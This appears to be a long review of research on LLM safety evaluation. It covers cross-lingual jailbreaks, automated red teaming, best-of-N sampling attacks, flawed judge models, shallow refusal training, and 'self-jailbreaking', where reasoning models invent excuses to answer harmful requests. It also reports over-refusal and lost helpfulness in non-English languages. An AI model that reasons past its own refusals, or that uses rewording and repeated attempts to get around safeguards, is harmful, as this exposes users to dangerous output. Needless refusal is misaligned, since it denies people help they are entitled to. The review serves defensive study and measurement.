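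Researchers can test for harms that translated prompts miss in several ways. The dataset used in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety* pairs each literal translation with a version adapted to local culture. Lim and colleagues used posts from local forums. Native speakers can also write test prompts from scratch, but prompts written separately in each language no longer match, so a difference in failure rates may come from the prompts. A sound evaluation probably needs both matched translations to compare languages and local prompts to find these harms.

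Local data can improve training as well as testing. The review describes a study of Hindi training data in which 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. It also cites evidence that teaching a model a new language can weaken its existing refusals, even when the new data is harmless. A developer who adds a language therefore needs to test safety again, including in the languages the model already handled. Some developers also add multilingual filters as separate protection.

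### Unequal protection

People often discuss weak refusals in low-resource languages as a security problem, because anyone with a translation tool can exploit them. Weak refusals also leave speakers of those languages less protected than English speakers, even without an attacker. One study in Lemofouet and colleagues' review found that users of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as users of high-resource languages.

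Safety training can also make a model less useful to speakers of these languages. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four large open models with versions whose refusals had been removed. They used harmless requests that sound alarming, in English and five other languages, and had a judge model choose the more helpful of each pair of responses. They define "safety cost" as the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the version without refusals. If it chose that version 40% of the time in English and 55% in Welsh, the safety cost would be 15 percentage points higher in Welsh.

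In most cases, safety training reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. Many of the languages had what Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty, with a greater loss of helpfulness and a smaller gain in safety than English. Qwen3-32B seemed to be an exception because it lost little helpfulness in some languages, but its safety training had little effect there. Even Chinese speakers, who got almost the same gain in safety as English speakers, usually lost more helpfulness.

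Over-refusal explained only part of the loss. On two of the three sets of requests, refusal rates hardly differed, but the safety-trained models gave less practical or less complete answers. A user cannot notice this without seeing the other response. The comparison assumes that removing refusals has similar side effects in every language.

More refusals alone won't make protection equal across languages, as the Hausa experiment showed. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered no more than 2% of harmful requests, a lower rate than most of the other open models. But it almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever language the user had written in, so someone in Latvia or Slovenia who doesn't read English wouldn't understand the refusal.

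## Automated search for rewordings, and how failures are counted

Researchers who test a model in Welsh or in a cipher are guessing that its safety training covers those inputs poorly. Automated search doesn't need such a guess, so it can find gaps nobody thought to look for. But it depends on scoring the model's responses, and the scores are often wrong.

### Evolutionary search

Genetic algorithms, the third class of prompt rewriting in Yi and colleagues' scheme, are a form of evolutionary search. Suppose a developer wants to find rewordings of an arithmetic question that cause a small model to answer incorrectly. The question is "Maya has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many are left?" (the answer is 29). The developer starts with a population of 20 wordings and asks the model each one ten times. Each wording's score is the share of its ten answers that are wrong.

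The developer then discards the low-scoring wordings and makes new ones from the rest by swapping words, reordering clauses or joining parts of two wordings. The developer scores and selects from the new population in the same way, and repeats the process. After many rounds, most of the remaining wordings may mention the seven pencils before the boxes, although the developer never suspected that the order mattered.

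A search can still miss gaps, because it only reaches wordings that its changes can produce. For example, a search that never translates the prompts won't find a weakness in Welsh.

The developer also has to check that each new wording still has the answer 29, or the search will count correct answers to a different question as failures. Some wordings will also look effective by chance. Suppose every wording has a 10% error rate. A given wording has a 1.3% chance of getting four or more wrong answers out of ten, but the chance that at least one of 100 wordings does is 72%. The developer should therefore retest the wordings that the search selects and count only the new answers.

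Researchers have published several attack frameworks that run this kind of search against safety-trained models.

### Red teaming before release

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before other people do. Developers automate part of it because human testers are slow and tend to try attacks they already know. Developers use the failures they find to decide what to fix, and can also turn them into training examples with a refusal as the preferred response.

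A search that keeps only the highest scores tends to fill up with variants of one wording. For the arithmetic question, it might return 50 wordings that all mention the seven pencils first, and training on those would teach the model little about questions in verse. Quality-diversity search keeps the best wording of each kind. The developer draws a grid, with length on one axis and style on the other, for example, and a new wording competes only with the one already in its square. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, an early use of this idea for safety, in which the squares stand for features such as the type of risk and the style of the prompt. It argues that safety training needs varied data for a model to resist a wide range of attacks.

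Later work trains an attacking model and a defending model together. Safety training usually relies on a fixed set of prompts, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) argues that this leaves models brittle. If the attacker keeps learning, the prompts change as the defender improves. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that training against an attacker that kept learning improved safety robustness by a further 17.33% over training against a fixed one. The resulting model also did better on a test of general helpfulness.

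*GPT-Red* (2026) reports a larger version, with one attacker and a varied set of defenders. The attacker would find a strategy, the defenders would learn to resist it, and the attacker would move on to another. The defenders also became more robust on tests held out from training. Training the attacker against several defenders made its attacks more diverse.

Automated search isn't guaranteed to produce diverse attacks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, one reinforcement learning method tended to narrow the attacks to a few kinds, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones. The developer then has a lot of new safety data with the same kind of gap as the old data.

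### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of producing a harmful answer. The chance of a safe response is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of n safe responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. A tester who sends the request once will almost certainly miss a failure that someone who sends it 1,000 times will probably find. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary use. A service that handles a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will give one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

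Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without rewording them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable response to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the researchers collected 10,000 responses to each, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

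A program that tries thousands of rewordings and eventually gets an answer may succeed because of the number of attempts rather than the wording. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrated this with an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unchanged requests, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier evaluation of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts, but the baseline came from a single attempt at each unchanged request. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

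Independence is a reasonable assumption when the same request is sent in separate conversations, because each response is randomly sampled anew. The assumption fails within a single conversation, where earlier refusals are part of the model's input, and when a person uses each refusal to decide what to try next. Providers may also limit an account's requests or suspend it before it makes a thousand attempts.

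The value of p also differs between requests. Suppose half of a tester's requests have p = 0.002 and the other half never produce a harmful answer. The average is 0.001, but after 1,000 attempts at each request, only 43% of the requests will have produced a harmful answer, compared with 63% if every request had p = 0.001.

Estimating p separately for each request can cause the opposite error, underestimating the risk from repeated attempts. A request with p = 0.002 has an 82% chance of producing nothing harmful in 100 attempts. A tester who sees no harmful answers then sets p to zero and predicts none in 1,000 attempts, when the true chance of at least one is 86%.

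Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting a smooth distribution of p to the results for all the requests, which allows for values that are small but not zero. On their model, the share of requests that have produced no harmful answer falls as a power of the number of attempts:

share left after N attempts ≈ share left after n attempts × (n/N)^α

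The constant α is estimated from the data. In an invented example, if 40% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will still not have succeeded after 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for separate estimates.

They also found that which of two methods works better can depend on the number of attempts. In one comparison, the method that did worse on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. A claim that one method "works better" is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts.

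### Forecasting rare failures

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events that are almost impossible to observe in testing will still occur with some regularity once the public uses a model. Collecting 10,000 responses to every request takes too much computation to do routinely, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate small probabilities with less.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sample responses from a version of the model deliberately made less safe, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the streaming service alters its assistant so that half the responses give away an ending, and each of those responses is 5,000 times as probable as before. In a sample of 500, 250 responses give an ending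 away, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a response. They add up to 0.05, which divided by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the original assistant. Direct sampling would need tens of thousands of responses to measure that rate well. In tests by Angell and colleagues, importance sampling matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many responses.

The method needs access to the model's parameters and depends on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes gives endings away in verse and the altered version almost never does, the sample will probably contain no verse and the estimate will be too low. If a single verse response did turn up, its enormous weight would push the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation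 in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They stop at intervals and shift effort towards the unfinished responses that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

Because their estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could also measure how ordinary rewording changes the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to get past refusals. The paraphrases often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about 1 in 8 million for the original request and 28% for the worst of its 25 paraphrases. Direct sampling could not confirm the smaller figure, but when the researchers sampled from the paraphrases with the highest estimates, they quickly found harmful answers. A tester who collected one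 response per wording would miss most of these shifts. Testing one wording therefore gives little information about the risk from a request that people can phrase in many ways.

A developer also wants to know about requests that nobody has sent yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst failure among tens of thousands of requests from a test of between 100 and 1,000. If n requests have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one response, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

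1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If three requests have failure probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the chance of at least one failure is 20.9%, nearly all of it from the third request. A forecast therefore has to get the few largest probabilities right. Jones and colleagues found that, on a suitable logarithmic scale, the largest probabilities grow along a nearly straight line as the number of requests increases. They fitted the line to the ten highest values in the small test and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

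They tested this on Anthropic models from 2024, with requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The forecast of the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. To save computing, in most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, but a smaller test with sampled responses also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

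The method assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries adapt. An evolutionary search breaks this assumption because it builds each round from the successes of the last. The forecasts are better suited to ordinary use, or to an attacker who keeps drawing from the same pool of wordings.

### Keyword checks and judge models

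All these figures depend on telling harmful answers from harmless ones. People would take too long to read millions of responses, so researchers use programs to do it.

The simplest program looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts a response without them as a success for the attacker. It will count a refusal in Welsh as a success, and an apology followed by a full answer as a refusal. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that a hand check of 50 responses scored this way found about 12% of the scores to be wrong, mostly because the program had counted ambiguous redirections as refusals. With so small a sample, the true error rate could be from about 5% to 24%.

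A judge model reads the whole response, but it also makes mistakes. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, people and a judge model labelled the same 500 responses and agreed on 90.8% of them. Of the 46 disagreements, 43 were false alarms, in which the tested model had refused and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as an explanation of the danger. The judge labelled 45.2% of the responses harmful, while people labelled 37.2% harmful.

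Judges also differ from one another. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges with human labels. One flagged many harmless answers. The other rarely did, but it agreed poorly with people on some models' responses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on individual responses, so it reports its results under several judges.

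*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most critical audit so far. The researchers tested four open models with plain requests and several kinds of attack. One judge picked out responses that looked harmful, and people labeled 6,642 of these. They considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round). On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

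The title overstates the evidence. People labelled only responses that a judge had already flagged, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result shows that judges are poor at separating real successes from convincing false alarms, which is a harder task than judging an ordinary mix of responses. It can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports results on a more ordinary mix of 300 responses, of which a judge model labelled 150 unsafe and people labelled 136 unsafe. The totals are close, but the judge and the people may not have picked the same responses.

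False alarms distort results most when a search makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, the same formula as before gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 responses. Angell and colleagues counted a request as answered if one response in 10,000 was harmful, and they used the same judge that had selected the responses for the audit, with much the same threshold. Some of Llama-3.1-8B's rise to 74.0% is therefore probably due to judge error. The audit's 22% can't be used to correct the figure, because it comes from a different mix of models and prompts.

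A search can also exploit the judge's errors. If a wording produces gibberish that the judge wrongly scores as harmful, the search makes more wordings like it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harmfulness did not clearly rise as the searches went on. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

A panel of judges doesn't solve this, because judges share weaknesses. On some requests, all the judges in the audit agreed with each other and disagreed with people. It helps more to count a success only after several responses to the same request have been flagged, since one false alarm is then not enough. The researchers also propose a test set limited to the 41 requests on which judges did best. That would make scores more reliable, but it could leave out subtle harms such as propaganda, which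 are hard to judge.

The same weakness affects defensive training, where a judge's score determines what the model learns. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, switching to another judge consistently improved the trained model's safety results.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set out how judge errors distort a success rate. Let α now be the true rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The expected result is

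measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

In their example, two models each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge's errors alone make the second model look considerably safer. The judge's errors can differ in this way when one model has a distinctive way of refusing, or when a kind of rewording produces unusual responses.

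False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured rate is then 5.85%, nearly six times too high. A tester who knows t and f can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate, but a small error in f can change the result a lot. If f were really 5.5%, the true rate would be about 0.4% instead of 1%.

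The number of attempts can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that scored one method on a single response per request and the other on the best of 392. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The reported success rates of 31% and 89% therefore can't show which method was better.

Researchers also use different rules for combining attempts. Most count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, while *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a rule under which every attempt must succeed. If each of five independent attempts has a 30% chance of success, the overall success rate is 83% under the "any" rule and 0.2% under the "all" rule. The "any" rule suits harms that a single answer could cause, and the "all" rule shows whether a wording works reliably.

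How a study counts unusable responses also affects its reported failure rate. In the knowledge distillation study, GPT-4o marked 88 of Llama-3-8B's responses to harmful requests in Swahili as safe, 129 as unsafe and 94 as invalid. The unsafe rate is 41% if the invalid responses count in the total and 59% if they don't. Models often misunderstand rewritten prompts, so this choice can change a study's conclusion.

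The test requests may not be harmful, as with some in MultiJail. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten requests about political activity from one published set with the company policy they were supposed to violate. Only one clearly violated it, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define a successful attack before measuring it, check that answering the test requests would meet that definition, and report the judge's error rates separately for each model and method. Researchers seldom report these separate rates, and without them a modest difference between two studies may not reflect a difference between the models.

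### The jailbreak tax

A judge can rate a response as harmful even if it is useless to the person who asked for it. Grading the quality of answers is hard because checking dangerous instructions takes expertise and raises obvious problems. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by using questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse school mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions, then applied eight jailbreak methods and checked whether the answers were right.

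The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak counts only questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. If a model normally gets 90% right and 45% after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

On the school mathematics problems, the jailbreaks reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 91%. The model normally got 94% of these problems right, so a 91% loss left it with about 8%. Methods that rewrote the request heavily could cause especially large losses. How often a method got past the refusal was not clearly related to how good the answers were. A larger model did not lose less accuracy, and harder problems did not consistently increase the loss.

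Teaching a model to refuse arithmetic is artificial, so the researchers also used the safety training that Claude 3.5 Haiku already had. They reworded mathematics problems to mention alarming things, such as bombs in place of apples, until the model refused. As a control, they made versions about unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only the problems the model solved in that form. Accuracy after a jailbreak fell by up to 26%. In the experiments with Llama, cancelling the instruction to refuse restored full accuracy, so the refusal training itself did not cause the loss.

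These results mean that an attack success rate can greatly overstate how much useful help an attacker gets. If a method gets past 80% of refusals and the resulting answers are right 45% of the time, only 36% of requests yield a correct answer. The results also add to the evidence that a jailbreak can damage a model's abilities as well as its refusals.

The study doesn't show that jailbreaks are harmless. Some methods reduce accuracy by almost nothing, and an attacker needs only one of them. Someone who can check an answer can keep asking until it is right, so a tax of 50% may add only a few attempts. Wrong answers can themselves be dangerous, because a person who can't check them may act on them. Accuracy on mathematics problems also has little bearing on the harm done by threatening messages or propaganda, which don't have to be correct to do damage.

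Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak restores the abilities a model had before it learned to refuse. Whether those abilities would help someone do harm is a separate question that depends partly on what the person could have found through a web search. The researchers suggest that developers give outside researchers access to versions of their models without refusal training. Outside researchers could then measure the loss of ability, or jailbreak tax, on tasks closer to the real danger, such as cybersecurity tasks.

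## Why the gaps persist

Testers and automated searches keep finding rewordings that get past refusals. Developers keep training on them, but new ones still work. Researchers disagree about how much of this problem better safety data would fix.

### Thin and mislabelled data

The simplest explanation is that safety data has too few examples of some kinds of request. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured this shortage by topic in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They sorted their training prompts and the prompts in three public safety tests into harm categories such as fraud and malware. The categories that each had under 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of the training set but 39% of the test prompts. After ordinary direct preference optimization, three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in these rare categories,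 compared with 16.5% in the common ones.

The researchers then trained the models on the same preference pairs in a different order. To rank the pairs by difficulty, they had each model respond to every prompt before training and compared its response with the two in the pair:

margin = similarity to the safe response − similarity to the unsafe response

Suppose the streaming service's assistant, before any safety training, gives a vague answer to one question about an ending. The answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the refusal and 0.4 to the summary, so the margin is 0.3 and the pair is easy. The assistant answers another question by describing the last scene. That answer has similarities of 0.2 and 0.8, so the margin is −0.6 and the pair is hard.

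Training went from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages. Within each stage, the pool of available pairs grew gradually. Between stages, the newly trained model replaced the frozen copy that direct preference optimization uses for comparison.

With no extra data, the rate of harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in the rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones, so more data is not the only remedy for thin coverage. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the rare categories improved by more percentage points, but both rates fell by about three quarters. Harmful responses were still about 1.7 times as frequent in the rare categories as in the common ones, compared with 1.8 times before.

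Across the three tests, training on the pairs in a fixed easy-to-hard order reduced the average rate of harmful responses from 23.5% to about 19%, while the full method reduced it to 9.9%. Other people had already removed these models' refusals. Versions that kept their original safety training had little room to improve, and the largest reduction on any test was from 6.7% to 3.8%.

These figures concern rare topics rather than rare wordings, such as a request on a common topic written in Welsh. The method also lowered the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%, but none of these attacks was designed to test unfamiliar languages or notations. Even for topics, the number of training examples is an imperfect predictor of the failure rate. Fraud made up 2.5% of the training prompts and had a failure rate of 36.2% after ordinary training, whereas child sexual abuse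 made up 0.9% and had a failure rate of zero.

Safety data can also be faulty. Kumar and colleagues built their training set from two public collections of preference pairs and used GPT-4o-mini to classify every response as safe or unsafe.

| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred response unsafe | Rejected response safe | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 43,452 | 82.2% | 2.1% | 6,962 |
| HH-RLHF | 49,388 | 6.6% | 87.2% | 3,969 |

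Keeping only the pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one left 12% of the total. Most of the discarded labels were correct by their dataset's own criteria. In the first dataset, "preferred" meant the safer of two responses, and both could be harmful. In the second, "rejected" often meant less helpful, so the rejected response could be a proper refusal.

Labels that mark one response as safer than another cause problems when a developer treats them as "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose a streaming service's assistant is meant to avoid spoilers, and one response describes the whole last scene while another reveals only who dies. An annotator would reasonably mark the second as safer, but training on that pair makes the assistant more likely to reveal who dies.

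The audit depends on the judge model, whose labels matched people's on 93% of 200 responses from the safety tests. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge labeled a harmful response safe. If it made similar mistakes in the audit, the 82.2% figure is somewhat too low and the 87.2% figure is somewhat too high.

A larger dataset does not necessarily help. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 45,175 pairs from another public source, about four times as many as before. After ordinary training on the larger set, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 58.5% of test prompts, compared with about 38% after training on the smaller one. For Llama 3, the rates were 72.2% and 22%. The researchers suspect that the larger set was noisier, even after cleaning. It also may not have been more varied, since it had only 4,617 different prompts. Each result comes from a single run.

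The data used to train separate filters can also be lopsided. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that two datasets label almost every refusal harmless.

Chance also affects where the gaps are. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models trained on the same data but with different random seeds in pretraining. Their vulnerability to individual prompts correlated at 0.81. Measurement noise explains only part of the difference between models, since repeated measurements of a single model agreed at about 0.95. The models shared most of their weak points, but some depended on the seed, and a developer could not find those by examining the training data.

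### Changes to the first few words

Another explanation is that safety training changes too little of what a model does. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Because each token depends on those before it, the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(it starts like an answer) × P(it continues, given that start)

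Suppose that when a user asks how a film ends, the streaming assistant starts its response with "The film ends" 0.1% of the time, and 95% of the responses that start this way give the ending away. The overall rate of spoilers is just under 0.1%, which looks safe. If rewording the question raises the chance of that opening to 20%, the overall rate becomes 19%. If training had also reduced the 95% to 5%, the same rewording would succeed only 1% of the time.

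Qi and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2 and Gemma, two families of open models that are now several generations old. The safety-trained Llama-2 model began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers gave it the start of a refusal to continue, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening words they supplied. A pretrained model was trained on many refusals and can finish one, so safety training can prevent many harmful responses just by making the first words of a refusal more likely.

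In a token-by-token comparison on harmful answers, the safety-trained and pretrained models' predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2 model went on to give a harmful response 42.1% of the time.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example responses don't start answering a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, and once these reliably start with a refusal, it rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised for continuing.

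Later work has looked for a cause in the training procedure. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that training updates stay concentrated on early tokens because the pretrained model's predictions for later tokens already fit the start of the response. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens get a stronger training signal because every later prediction depends on them.

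Qi and colleagues found that different examples could counter this tendency. They trained the Llama-2 model further on 256 harmful requests, placing part of a harmful answer before the refusal in half the cases. For the streaming service, such an example might read, "The film ends when the sister I'm sorry, I can't discuss endings." No person would write that sentence, but it teaches the model to refuse even after it has started a bad answer. The training reduced harmful responses from 42.1% to 2.8% when five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when 40 were supplied. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

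Safety training can also have deeper effects without examples of this kind. In the curriculum experiments, the staged method made harmful text less probable throughout a response, including 20 to 100 tokens in. *ShallowDefend* describes a model that assesses the request in writing and commits to a decision before it replies. The effects of training were spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the safety of the reply changed to match.

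Shallow training would help explain why prompt rewriting works, because if a new wording prevents the usual opening refusal, little else would stop the model from answering. But Qi and colleagues did not test translated or encoded requests. A model that has learned to recover from a bad start in English might still fail to do so in Welsh, because the recovery examples would have coverage gaps too.

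### When reasoning overrides a refusal

A model can also identify a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Studies of low-resource languages found this by examining models' internal activity. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so this can be visible in their text.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open models that developers had trained further on harmless mathematics, science or programming problems to improve their reasoning. Before this training, the models answered fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, they answered 60% to 95% of the same requests, with no rewording. The cutoff for a harmful answer was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so these rates include mildly harmful answers.

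In many cases the model's own reasoning contained an excuse for answering. In a harmless equivalent, a customer asks the streaming assistant how a film ends. The assistant reasons that it should not reveal endings, but then answers on the grounds that the customer has probably seen the film, which the customer never said. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It occurred in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so it explains only part of the problem.

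In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning. When the researchers asked directly whether each request was safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. This second result is weaker than it looks because every request in the test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

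To test whether the excuses caused the harmful answers or merely accompanied them, Yong and Bach had a model rewrite each excusing sentence until it contained no excuse, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. The original sentences weakened the tested model's internal signal associated with harm and strengthened the one associated with compliance, while the rewritten sentences had almost no effect on either. When the researchers strengthened the harm signal after an excuse, the tested model refused more often.

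Retraining the model with 50 examples of reasoning about safety added to its 1,000 reasoning problems was enough to restore refusals. The retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning, so the training mostly taught the model to refuse despite the excuses. The evaluation was mainly in English, so it is unclear whether 50 English examples would have the same effect in other languages.

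This is evidence that missing coverage doesn't explain every failure. The requests were in plain English, which safety training covers best, and the models had refused them before. The remedy was still to add training examples, this time of reasoning that ends in a refusal.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that a model can continue a harmful response even when its internal activity contains the information needed to stop. As the response went on, the activity at certain marker tokens distinguished it more and more clearly from harmless text.

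Excessive agreeableness does not seem to be a major reason why models comply with harmful requests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested this by training models to agree with users less. In one model, sycophancy fell by 62.0% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but refusals of harmful requests rose by only 2.1% in relative terms.

### How far one repair reaches

Training cannot include every way of writing a request, but whether this matters depends on how much a model learns from each example.

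A formal model in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 rewordings work against the streaming assistant, and testers come across them at random, with repeats. If each repair fixes only the rewording that a tester found, the expected number of finds before all 100 are fixed is

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519

Suppose 100 rewordings get past a model's safety training, testers find them at random, each equally likely, and each repair fixes only the rewording found. Fixing all 100 takes about 519 finds on average. More than half of those go into the last ten rewordings, because by then nearly every find is a repeat. If the rewordings instead fall into ten families of ten, and each repair fixes a whole family, the expected number drops to 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29. A large number of rewordings is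 therefore manageable if most of them exploit a few weaknesses and repairs address those weaknesses.

Several experiments suggest that refusals learned through ordinary fine-tuning often do not carry over to other jailbreak prompts. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to refuse particular jailbreak prompts and then tested them on others. The models refused a test prompt more often when its numerical representation was closer to those of the training prompts. Long, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, found that training models to refuse requests in one altered form did not protect them even against close variants.

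Wang and colleagues use this to argue against fixed test sets. Suppose a tester reports that the streaming assistant reveals endings when asked in rhyming couplets, and its developer trains it to refuse those couplets. When the tester sends them again, the assistant refuses. The developer may have fixed the problem for verse in general or only for those couplets, and repeating the test can't show which. The tester needs new verses, some quite unlike the old ones.

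In a simplified version of the theory, the possible prompts lie on a circle, and each training example protects every prompt within a fixed distance. If that distance is below a critical value, a tester who moves around the circle keeps finding unprotected prompts for a number of rounds proportional to the number of prompts. If the distance is above that value, the developer can generate variations on the reported prompts that protect prompts the tester has not reached yet.

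Some methods extend protection much further. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that learns which of a model's internal components to strengthen or weaken. When trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% when its training also included two kinds of jailbreak. It also refused 10.32% of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal.

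The apparent conflict with the results on local learning may come from differences in methods and attacks. The jailbreaks in the training comparison were human-written prompts and prompts with automatically optimised text attached, neither of which is mainly a change of language or notation. Li and colleagues tested encoded text and found that refusal examples in plain English barely helped, while the same examples in the encoded notation restored most of the model's safety. A defence that generalises across one set of attacks therefore may not cover unfamiliar forms of text.

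### New abilities and the cost of refusing more

Even a developer who closes every known gap has to check for new ones in the next model, since it may be able to read forms of text that the safety data does not cover.

In the curriculum study, Kumar and colleagues found some evidence that the same safety data can work less well in larger models. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same preference data. With ordinary training, the rate of harmful responses rose from under 10% in the smallest model to about 33% in the largest, but with the staged method it stayed between 2% and 8% at all three sizes. The larger models may simply have been better at producing answers that the judge recognised as harmful. Each size had only one run, and the largest model is small by current standards, so extending the trend to commercial models would be risky.

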